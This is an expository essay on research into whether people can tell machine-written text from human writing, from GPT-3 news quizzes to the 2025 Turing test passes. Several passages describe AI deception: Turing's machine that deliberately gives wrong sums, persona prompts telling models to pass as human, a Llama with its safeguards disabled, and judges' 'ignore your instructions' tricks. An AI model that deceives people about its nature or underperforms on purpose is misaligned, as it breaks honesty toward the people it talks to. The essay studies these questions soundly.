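In 2020 Brown and colleagues made a quiz from 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. Each was paired with either the real article or one written by a model, both about 200 words long. Around 80 Americans took the quiz for each model. Those tested on the full GPT-3 were 52% accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%, which is consistent with guessing. The score excludes the 8% of answers that were "I don't know", but counting those as random guesses would not change it.

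Participants were 86% accurate when a small model wrote deliberately bad articles, so carelessness does not explain their 52% accuracy on GPT-3. Accuracy was similar for longer articles of about 500 words, at 88% for the bad model and 52% for GPT-3. In the GPT-3 article that participants found easiest to identify, the television presenter Megyn Kelly tells the actor Joaquin Phoenix three times in a row that he can change his mind. Even so, only 61% of those who gave a judgement attributed it to a machine.

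Brown and colleagues ran the same quiz with seven smaller versions of the model. Readers' accuracy was 76% for the smallest, with 125 million parameters, 62% for one with 2.7 billion, 55% for one with 13 billion and 52% for the full model, with 175 billion. The decline was not perfectly regular, but accuracy did not drop suddenly at any size. This suggests that, at least for short news articles, machine text became harder to recognize gradually as models grew to the size of GPT-3.

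### The two models under the same conditions

The 71% for GPT-2 and the 52% for GPT-3 come from different texts and different readers, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They collected 50 human stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes, and had the full GPT-2 and GPT-3 each write 50 of every kind. They cut each text at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers judged five texts of one kind, some by people and some by one of the two models, for a total of 3,900 judgments.

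The workers told human from machine text correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. It fell from 57% to 51% for news and from 55% to 50% for recipes. These readers did no better than chance with GPT-3, but they had done only a little better than chance with GPT-2.

The conditions may also have favored GPT-3. Both models received three human-written examples before each new task, and GPT-3 was particularly good at learning from examples in the prompt. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that people did not typically use GPT-2 this way. The human stories were unfiltered Reddit posts, so they did not set a high literary standard for either model.

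The workers also had to explain their answers, and the researchers sorted the reasons given in 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, 25% concerned content, and the rest concerned what machines can or cannot do. Workers often disagreed about whether formality, spelling mistakes or clarity suggested a human or a machine. One wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Another thought a person must have written GPT-3's story about an honest pirate, because a machine would not understand his wish to be at home with his wife and son.

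Many of these workers were therefore looking for faults that GPT-3 no longer had. Clark and colleagues tried three quick ways of training 1,170 new workers. Written advice about what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, and side-by-side comparisons of human and machine texts raised it to 53%. Practice on three examples, with the answers explained, raised it to 55%, the only statistically significant improvement. After training, half of the reasons workers gave were about content, but this focus did not make them much better at the task.

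Workers earned $1.25 for judging five texts and explaining each answer, so they had little reason to read slowly. But later experiments also found that untrained readers performed near chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about suspicion in online book reviews, cites six experiments on machine-written self-presentations, in which 4,600 participants were 50% to 52% accurate.

### Inability and leaning towards "human"

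Accuracy may be near 50% because readers cannot tell the texts apart, or because response bias, a preference for one answer, is so strong that they make little use of what they notice. Clark and colleagues' figures for GPT-3's stories make it possible to separate the two causes.

The workers called 36% of GPT-3's stories machine-written. Across all the human and machine stories, they answered "human" 62% of the time and therefore "machine" 38% of the time. Since half of the stories were GPT-3's, the workers must have called about 40% of the human stories machine-written.

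| | Workers answered "machine" | Workers answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by GPT-3 | 36% | 64% |
| Stories by people | 40% | 60% |

The correct answers are the 36% in the upper row and the 60% in the lower row, and their average is 48%. More generally, with equal numbers of human and machine texts:

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of machine texts called "machine" − share of human texts called "machine")

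How far accuracy rises above chance depends only on the difference between the two shares. Here the difference is −4 points, close to zero. For GPT-2's stories, the same calculation gives shares of 56% and about 34%, a difference of 22 points, and accuracy is a little above 60%.

The workers clearly leaned towards answering "human", but that doesn't explain their failure. If they had answered "machine" just as rarely but always correctly, they would have identified 76% of GPT-3's stories and all of the human ones, for an accuracy of 88%. A much stronger bias could have hidden real ability, since someone who answers "machine" only 5% of the time can score at most 55%.

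Training with side-by-side comparisons gave a similar result. Afterwards, workers called 48% of the stories human, so the bias was gone, but their accuracy was only 56%. They labeled 57% of the machine stories and about 46% of the human stories "machine".

Response bias can also make a machine's success look greater than it is. Readers took 64% of GPT-3's stories for human, but they took only 60% of the human stories for human, so the 64% mostly reflects how readily they answered "human". Reported alone, the 64% would suggest that the model had passed comfortably.

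*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites a poetry experiment in which readers were right 46.6% of the time. Readers who could see no difference would score 50% in the long run, so a reliably lower score means that readers noticed some difference and took it for a sign of the wrong author. Brown and colleagues had already noted that accuracy could fall below chance if a model's articles were consistently more impressive than human ones. Such texts would pass for human but still be distinguishable from human writing.

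### Finding where the machine takes over

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tested detection with a game in which players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The passage began with human writing, and in most rounds the text switched at some point to a model's output, usually GPT-2's. The player had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. John Seabrook had set people a similar task in 2019, asking them where Steven Pinker's words ended and GPT-2's began.

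After discarding suspicious and unbalanced data, the researchers had 21,646 judgments. Players picked the exact sentence where the machine text began 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In rounds that contained machine text, they stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time, though often not the first one.

As a check, some passages switched to an unrelated news article written by a human rather than to a model's text. Dugan and colleagues expected players to find these very easy. The game awarded five points for picking the exact sentence where the switch happened and one fewer for each sentence of delay. Players averaged only 2.75 points on these rounds, compared with 2.08 overall and 1.31 for random play. If people often miss an abrupt change of subject, some of their misses with GPT-2 probably came from inattention or uncertainty about when to stop. The exact-sentence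 score therefore understates how visible GPT-2's faults were.

Players spotted machine text more easily in recipes than in stories or news. They could check each step against the ingredients, so an instruction to mix in cream looked suspicious if cream was not listed. Their reasons for suspicion involved common sense 26% of the time in recipes but only 10% in news and stories. How well a model passes for human therefore depends partly on whether the genre contains details readers can check.

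### Readers in 2025 and 2026

The results of recent studies, which test newer models, depend heavily on who is reading. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people texts in ten genres, half of them written by machines. The readers were right about 59% of the time and guessed "human" slightly more often than "machine". *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. These scores are somewhat better than those for GPT-3, but the texts and readers differ too much to conclude that people have improved. The same review lists an experiment in which eight spine surgeons could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements, though with so few readers the experiment could have detected only a large ability to do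 so.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded that people cannot tell machine text from human text. Their 1,054 participants rated news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings for machine and human text did not differ significantly. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments followed the same proportions, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, were also well behind the best models of 2026.

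Practised readers have done far better. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out how well people could do at best, so they recruited 19 students and researchers who worked on language technology instead of ordinary readers. The participants judged nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages and averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages and 16 datasets.

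In most of these judgments, the reader saw one human text and one machine text and had to choose between them. This is easier than judging a single text, because both texts provide evidence. In the simplest mathematical model of such tasks, a person who is right about 76% of single texts would be right about 84% of pairs. But pairing cannot fully explain the readers' accuracy, since three Chinese readers scored 97% on student essays even when a pair could also contain two human texts or none.

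The average also includes some failures. The one reader of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles scored 50.7% despite seeing them in pairs. The one reader of Arabic tweets, who judged them singly, scored 50.1%. This person recognized 81% of the human tweets in Gulf dialect but only 29% of the machine-written ones, which looks mostly like a habit of answering "human".

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested experienced and inexperienced users of language models on the same articles. They paired articles from eight American publications with machine versions that had the same titles and subtitles, and showed readers one article at a time in random order. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing judged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones to be machine-written, which was barely better than guessing.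 Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five people who regularly used language models for writing or editing correctly identified 93% of the machine articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

Over five rounds and 300 articles, a majority vote of the five practised readers was wrong only once. Voting makes a group look better than its members. If five people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99% of the time. Individually, the five readers were right between 79% and 96% of the time, still far above the scores of ordinary readers. The last two rounds used o1-pro, a then-new OpenAI model, and in the final round it had instructions to avoid the clues that the readers had named.

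### Why practised readers do better

Part of the difference may come from how Russell and colleagues recruited their experts. They began with five people, noticed that one was almost perfect at the task, and hired four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit for a living may have been good at judging prose before they used ChatGPT, and five readers are too few to show how common such skill is among its users.

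An experiment in Czech gives stronger evidence that practice itself matters, because the researchers chose at random who received feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native speakers pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Half of the readers learned after each pair whether they had been right, and they became significantly more accurate. The others got their results only at the end, and they made the most errors when they felt most confident.

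Readers in the Czech study started with mistaken ideas about machine text, including that its style would be rigid. The unpractised American readers had similar misconceptions, taking any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine and believing that people write more grammatically than programs do. The practised readers knew which words ChatGPT overused and expected human writers to make more mistakes.

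Most people have few chances to correct such beliefs, because nobody tells them who wrote the reviews and articles they read. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows where each draft came from, so they regularly see labeled examples. This would explain how the five American experts did so well even though Russell and colleagues gave them no feedback during the study.

English teachers are a middle case, since they know student writing well but had less experience with machine essays. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ArguGPT*, tested whether 43 of them in China could tell student essays from essays by models ranging from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Their accuracy was 61.6% at first and 67.7% after a short round of self-training.

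Players in the takeover game saw the true authorship after every round, but one group still did not improve. The group that did improve also had a detailed guide and earned course credit based on its score. Readers may need an incentive to study their mistakes as well as feedback that reveals them.

Practice can also become outdated. One of the five American experts relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often. This person caught only 80% of the articles by Anthropic's model Claude and mistook 30% of the human ones for machine text. Another expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. O1-pro used both freely, and this reader's detection rate fell from 93% in the previous round to 17%, then to zero when the model was instructed to hide its habits. These readers had partly learned how particular models wrote in 2024.

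### How the choice of settings affects the score

The researchers in all of these experiments chose how to instruct the model, and that choice can change the result. Wang and colleagues asked their readers to describe how they recognized the machine texts, then had them write new prompts telling the models to avoid those faults. Average detection accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5% with the same models, so a high detection score may partly reflect a poor prompt.

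Milička and colleagues set GPT-4o to minimize randomness, which can make a model repeat itself. In their sample trial, the machine passage introduces a mushroom expert and then repeatedly states what the expert loves about mushrooms, including their scent, shape and colors, until the excerpt ends. Even a reader who had never seen machine text might well find this suspicious. The random assignment still makes the effect of feedback credible, but the readers' accuracy on these passages might not carry over to GPT-4o at its usual settings.

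### Software as the reader

In 2019 Ippolito and colleagues trained a detection program that could identify GPT-2's passages when Mechanical Turk workers could not. Such programs needed many thousands of labeled examples. By late 2026 general-purpose language models could do the same task from a simple instruction.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on more than 36,000 documents, without reference texts or internet access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who had written the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

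Machine writing still differs measurably from human writing, six years after the 2020 experiments in which untrained readers could not reliably identify GPT-3's short articles. Those readers read quickly and had little idea what to look for. The result was a real achievement, and most readers of a news site are probably much like them, but it did not show that GPT-3 could pass for human with careful, informed readers.

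### Identifying a machine and calling its text human-like

Readers in these studies judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They do not say what they would require before calling a text human-like, and the two judgments can differ. The practised American readers sometimes identified machine articles by their flawless grammar, even though those articles met the standard of fluency.

Better detection also does not show that people have raised their standards. The Czech readers who received feedback improved within a single session as they learned which features were signs of a machine, but nothing suggests that they changed their minds about what good or human-like writing is. None of these studies asked the same people for their criteria before and after a new model appeared.

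The task is also artificial. Participants know that some of the texts come from machines, whereas people reading the news usually have no such warning. But participants cannot question the writer, as a judge in a live conversation can. Detection studies could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often machine text fools people in ordinary life.

Researchers who evaluate text generators, though, openly changed their standard. In 2019 Ippolito and colleagues called human ratings of quality the "gold-standard". In 2021, after finding that workers could not tell GPT-3's texts from human ones, Clark and colleagues recommended relying less on quick judgments of human-likeness and asking instead whether a text is useful, such as by giving good advice.

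This does not meet the definition of moving the goalposts, though it looks similar, because Clark and colleagues accepted the result. They wrote that GPT-3 "can successfully mimic human-authored text across several domains", and gave that as a reason for testing something harder. They did criticize the old test, arguing that workers mostly judged spelling and style. They based that criticism on the workers' own explanations, and it would have applied equally to a test that GPT-3 had failed.

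## Conversation tests, from Turing's proposal to 2026

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. Unlike readers in a detection study, who get a finished text and cannot question its author, the judge can change the subject, return to an earlier answer or ask something nobody has asked before. In 2020, short news articles written by GPT-3 passed for human work, but no language model passed a controlled test with a judge, a person and a machine until 2025.

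### What Turing proposed

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most researchers have since used a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

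Turing's sample questions covered poetry, arithmetic and chess. In the arithmetic example, the answer to 34,957 plus 70,764, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to deceive the interrogator, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

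He also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. By the end of the century, he expected, people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This second forecast is nearly the opposite of raising the standard as machines improve, since Turing expected people to become more willing to apply the word "thinking" to machines.

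Turing's first forecast was only a prediction of what computers would achieve by about 2000, but some people have treated it as a pass mark and say a machine passes if judges are wrong at least 30% of the time. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper that the original game between a man and a woman sets the standard for scoring. If interrogators went wrong in 40% of those games, a machine would have to mislead them about 40% of the time.

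Turing described a harder version, with no questions barred, in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. He thought it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". An introduction to the transcript, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), notes that he also replaced the single interrogator with a jury, which would have to judge many times and would sometimes be questioning a real man. The jurors were not supposed to be experts on machines.

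Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking. Copeland argues that Turing did not intend it as a definition, because he accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail. On this reading, passing is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks, but it is not required. Turing was one of the few people in this debate to say in advance what they would accept as sufficient, and he did so 75 years before a language model passed.

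### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

For several decades the businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual Turing test contest. Judges exchanged typed messages with people and programs and tried to guess which were which. Biever (2023) reported in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* that the contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticized the first contest in a 1994 paper whose title called it a "restricted Turing test", because each program had to discuss only one topic. A year later the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the Turing test itself as a goal for their field. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes them as saying that a program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble" to succeed. They wanted computers to extend human abilities instead of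 mimicking them.

In June 2014 the organizers of another contest, in London, announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of its judges that it was human. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge easier to excuse. Copeland published an article within days arguing that it had not passed, and Proudfoot agreed with him.

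Turing's rules allowed the pretence. Proudfoot notes that because Turing permitted tricks, a machine could pose as a foreigner who knew little of the local culture. The 30% pass mark was much harder to defend, because the organizers had taken it from Turing's forecast. Critics who rejected the result on that ground were keeping to the comparison he had proposed in 1950.

### The test that language models passed

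Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported the first pass under controlled conditions. They had released the main results as a preprint in 2025. Each judge saw two chat windows side by side, with a person answering in one and a machine in the other. The judge sent the first message in each window, and no message could exceed 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which was the human. The 126 students and 158 online participants each played four rounds as the judge and four as the person answering. They played 1,023 games in all, with a median length of eight messages.

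Each judge had to choose exactly one of the two as human, so a general tendency to answer "human" could not help the machine, as it can when people judge one text or chat partner at a time. Judges could also compare the machine directly with a real person. In earlier tests with one chat partner, judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. When earlier tests paired a person with an older language model, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

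Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. The other models got a shorter prompt, which contained instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human, along with recent news and facts about the game. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

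The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. It also includes a later experiment with 15-minute conversations.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
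| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges identified the human in no more than 50% of games, the rate expected from guessing. The same judges identified the human in 77% of games against ELIZA, so carelessness does not explain the passes.

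Whether a machine passes also depends heavily on the pass mark. Judges were right in 64% of the games GPT-4.5 played without the persona, which would have fulfilled Turing's forecast of no more than 70%, but its 36% win rate fell well short of 50%. At the 30% mark that the organizers used for Eugene Goostman, ELIZA would have come within three percentage points of passing with the online participants. Jones and Bergen awarded a pass under the stricter mark of 2025, so it was not a way to deny machines one.

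Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, so they had noticed a difference between it and the real person but misread it. Llama's 56% is, strictly speaking, better evidence that judges could not tell a machine from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that real people would also differ from one another in such a game, because some match a judge's idea of a human better than others do. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

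### What the judges asked and noticed

Turing had imagined judges asking about sonnets, sums and chess. Judges instead made small talk in 61% of games, about personal details such as the other party's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The judges' explanations followed the same pattern. The most common reasons concerned style, such as a typing error or a casual phrase (27%), and the flow of the conversation, such as whether a player kept avoiding questions (23%). Many judges had a feeling they couldn't explain. Verdicts that cited a player's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, because a player who did not know something was more likely to be human. To pass as human, a model trained on much of the web therefore has to avoid showing too much knowledge, much as Turing's imagined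 machine had to give wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it did not resemble the polite, knowledgeable chatbots that most people had met by 2025. One thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4o without a persona did resemble those chatbots, which probably helps explain why it did no better than ELIZA, a program about sixty years older. Judges were comparing each player with their idea of an AI as well as their idea of a person, and their idea of an AI changes whenever the familiar chatbots change.

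The judges who did best typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Kevin Lacker had recommended nonsense questions in 2020. Few judges used these methods, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

### Turing-like tests in six tasks

A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. In 72,191 trials, 1,916 other people then judged whether answers came from a person or a machine. Half of the answers in the trials were human.

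Three of the tasks involved language: writing a caption for a picture, giving the first word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three involved vision: naming the main color in a picture, listing three things in it, and moving the eyes over it.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
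| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main color | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The last column is equivalent to accuracy, and judges did slightly better than chance on every task. In the language tasks, they leaned towards answering "human" and mistook more than half of the machines' answers for a person's. A version of GPT-3 was the best imitator in word association, where judges recognized only 41% of its answers as a machine's. But a single word gives a judge very little evidence, and a model trained to predict the next word is well suited to this task.

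Zhang and colleagues call these tests "Turing-like", acknowledging that they were not Turing tests. The main conversation task was closer to a detection study than to Turing's game. Judges read a finished exchange of up to 24 messages on a set topic and could not ask anything, and the people who had written the messages were not trying to expose a machine.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version on a phone app, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to GPT-3, for up to 20 exchanges. The judges told them apart every time, even when the researchers asked the human players to imitate a machine. GPT-3.5 could draw on invented personal profiles, but it struggled to express feelings, answered technical questions with suspicious ease, and sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program. The speed and length of its replies may also have given it away,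 despite artificial delays and word limits.

The researchers repeated the live test with a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards they had disabled, so that it would not give itself away by refusing. Over 188 trials, 28 judges no longer had a perfect record, although they did better as conversations grew longer. GPT-3.5's failure therefore probably came partly from its training as an assistant rather than from an inability to write like a person. But the two experiments used different models, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed.

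The results of live conversation tests complicate the claim that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the dividing line. In 2020, untrained readers could not recognize GPT-3's short articles as machine-written, but judges who could ask questions still identified its successor, GPT-3.5, every time. For live conversation, the evidence places the dividing line between GPT-3.5 and the persona-prompted models of 2025. A more exact date isn't possible because the experiments differed in their prompts and judges as well as their models.

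### How people received the pass

The pass seems to have drawn little attention for such a famous test. Two days after the journal version appeared, Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) covered it on the psychology news site PsyPost, cautioning that a pass does not show human intelligence or consciousness. By then the preprint had been public for about a year and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Headlines had also announced the result prematurely. In 2023, Biever's article appeared online under the title "ChatGPT broke the Turing test", and the technology site TechRadar reported that ChatGPT had passed. The quiet reception in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that people had raised their standard, since many may have thought the matter was already settled.

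The scholarly review *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* treats the Turing test, "at least as initially conceptualised", as passed, though it notes doubts about the test's validity. However, in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing the preprint, the poster wrote that people should not yet say AI had passed.

Others want to drop the test altogether. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research center CHIA, describes an article published in *Science* that August whose authors oppose measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. The article appeared after a model had passed the test, but Hayes and Ford had made a similar case thirty years before that pass. By CHIA's account, researchers had largely given up the test as a formal benchmark years earlier.

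### The objections and their dates

Critics of the 2025 result can object that five minutes is too short, that ordinary people make poor judges, that the persona explains the result, or that the models deceived people without thinking. If these objections appeared only after the models passed, that would support the charge that critics changed their standard to avoid accepting the result.

Turing's forecast specified five minutes of questioning, but people had asked for longer tests well before 2025. A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, so a critic who rejects five-minute tests now has not necessarily changed standards.

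To answer the objection, Jones and Bergen ran an experiment with 205 new online participants, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. The participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages in each conversation. Judges still could not pick out the human more often than chance when facing GPT-5 or Llama 3.1. Llama fooled 56% of these judges, compared with 65% of the online judges who had five minutes. With about 150 games in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be luck, so the experiment does not settle whether extra time helps a little. It shows that the pass did not depend on a five-minute limit, but it did not test two-hour games, in which a judge could look for contradictions between distant parts of the conversation.

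The complaint that fallible human judges make the test too easy is much older. Philosophers and AI researchers were making it by 1964, and again in 1995. But Turing had specified an average interrogator in 1950, and in 1952 a jury without expertise in machines. Using ordinary judges therefore followed his proposal, even if it was a poor way to find out whether anyone could identify the machine.

Evidence on whether experts would do better is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. But Zhang and colleagues tested 33 AI experts on their language tasks and found them better than other judges at recognizing machine answers, though not human ones. Some practised readers of ChatGPT's prose also recognize machine articles almost perfectly. Chat messages of up to 300 characters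 offer far fewer clues than an article, and people can use a chatbot often without studying how it writes. Jones and Bergen suggest a test with selected and trained judges, which could well have a different result.

Personas also drew objections in 2014, when Eugene Goostman's age and nationality excused its mistakes. Jones and Bergen argue that every program needs instructions, since ELIZA also ran on rules written by a person. A language model with no instructions would fail trivially, because it would admit to being an AI. They add that further training could give a model the same behavior without a prompt.

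This reply is convincing about whether the models passed, since Turing allowed tricks and the researchers fixed the prompt before the games began, but less convincing about who deserves the credit. GPT-4.5's shorter prompt already included the instruction to seem human, but the model succeeded in only 36% of games until people also specified what sort of human to be. Bergen made the same distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". GPT-4.5 got more help than a human player did, but less than GPT-2 did when OpenAI picked its best samples, because nobody selected GPT-4.5's replies during a game.

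The objection that a machine could pass the test without thinking is older than Turing's paper. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either, since we also judge them by what they say and do. He thought most people who made the objection would accept his test rather than doubt that other people think.

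In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy gave the objection a more precise form. They imagined a machine that stored a reply to every possible input and looked up the right one. It could pass, but hardly anyone would say that it thought. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland answers that such a table would be astronomically large, so no real machine could use one. The example would defeat a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every imaginable case, but Turing needed his criterion to hold only for machines that someone could build. GPT-4.5 computes each new token from the conversation so far instead of looking up a stored reply, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it, though this doesn't show that the model thinks.

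The judges' behavior in 2025 gives the old objection new support. Turing expected the game to draw on almost every field of human knowledge, but most judges chatted about daily life and judged players to be human if they sounded casual and a little ignorant. A model can sound that way without showing much reasoning. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

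Turing had offered success in the test as a criterion for thinking, but when a machine succeeded, Jones and Bergen, who ran the test, declined to draw his conclusion. This looks like a standard changing after a machine has met it, though Turing and the researchers are different people. Jones and Bergen accept that the models passed and that they can imitate people in short conversations. They doubt that the test measures intelligence mainly because of what the judges asked, which nobody could have observed in these games before running them.

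## The signs readers now look for in machine writing

In 2021 one reader in Clark and colleagues' experiment expected a machine to make spelling mistakes. By 2025 judges in live chats were treating typing errors as evidence of a person. Readers seem to have gone from taking mistakes as a sign of machine writing to taking polish as one. Texts in journals, on the web and on Wikipedia partly support this change.

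A sign is a feature that readers treat as evidence of who wrote a text. Readers can learn new signs without changing the criteria for human-like writing, just as a bank clerk can learn to spot a new kind of forgery without changing what counts as a genuine banknote.

### Mistakes in early machine writing

Untrained readers could not reliably tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short text. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) instead asked readers to mark what was wrong with a text. Each text was a paragraph that continued the first sentence of a news article from January 2020, and the readers did not know whether a person or a model had written it. Ten paid workers who had passed a training test read each paragraph, highlighted any problems and sorted them into ten types. Workers marked about 41,000 passages in 1,300 paragraphs.

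Some of the types were language errors, such as bad grammar, repetition and self-contradiction. Others were factual errors, such as bad arithmetic, breaches of common sense and false statements like a reference to "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". The last two types, technical jargon and claims a reader would have to look up, were obstacles for the reader rather than errors.

GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than GPT-2 and was less often incoherent, but human writers did better than both. GPT-3's grammar was no better than that of the largest GPT-2 model. The human articles contained the most jargon and the most claims that needed checking. Workers who looked for specific faults could therefore find differences that readers missed when they only guessed at the author. But when GPT-3 was set to always choose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, workers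 marked about as few errors in its text as in human text, so even in 2021 a lack of obvious errors was weak evidence of a human author.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, examined which signs readers used to identify AI writing and whether those signs were reliable. Participants judged whether a person or AI had written job application, dating and holiday rental profiles, and did little better than guessing. A separate group of 1,300 workers labeled faults in the profiles without judging who or what had written them.

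| Fault | Machine profiles | Human profiles | How readers took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 13.6% | 9.6% | As a machine's, correctly |
| Repetition | 12.7% | 7.1% | As a machine's, correctly |
| Grammar problems | 14.8% | 19.6% | As a machine's, wrongly |

Bad grammar was already a slight sign of a human author, but readers on average still took it as a sign of a machine. They also wrongly associated long words and unusual word pairs with machines. A rule based only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time, so even the valid signs were weak. When Jakesch and colleagues selected machine profiles with the features that readers associated with people, readers judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the real human profiles.

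### What Wikipedia's editors look for

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have compiled one of the most detailed lists of newer signs. They formed WikiProject AI Cleanup after some of them noticed what one described to 404 Media as "unnatural writing" (*The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*). Their guide, *Signs of AI writing*, collects examples from articles, drafts and discussions. One calls the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The sentence is grammatical and may be true, but the editors object that models attach this kind of importance to almost any subject, including a town's road network and the origin of a place name.

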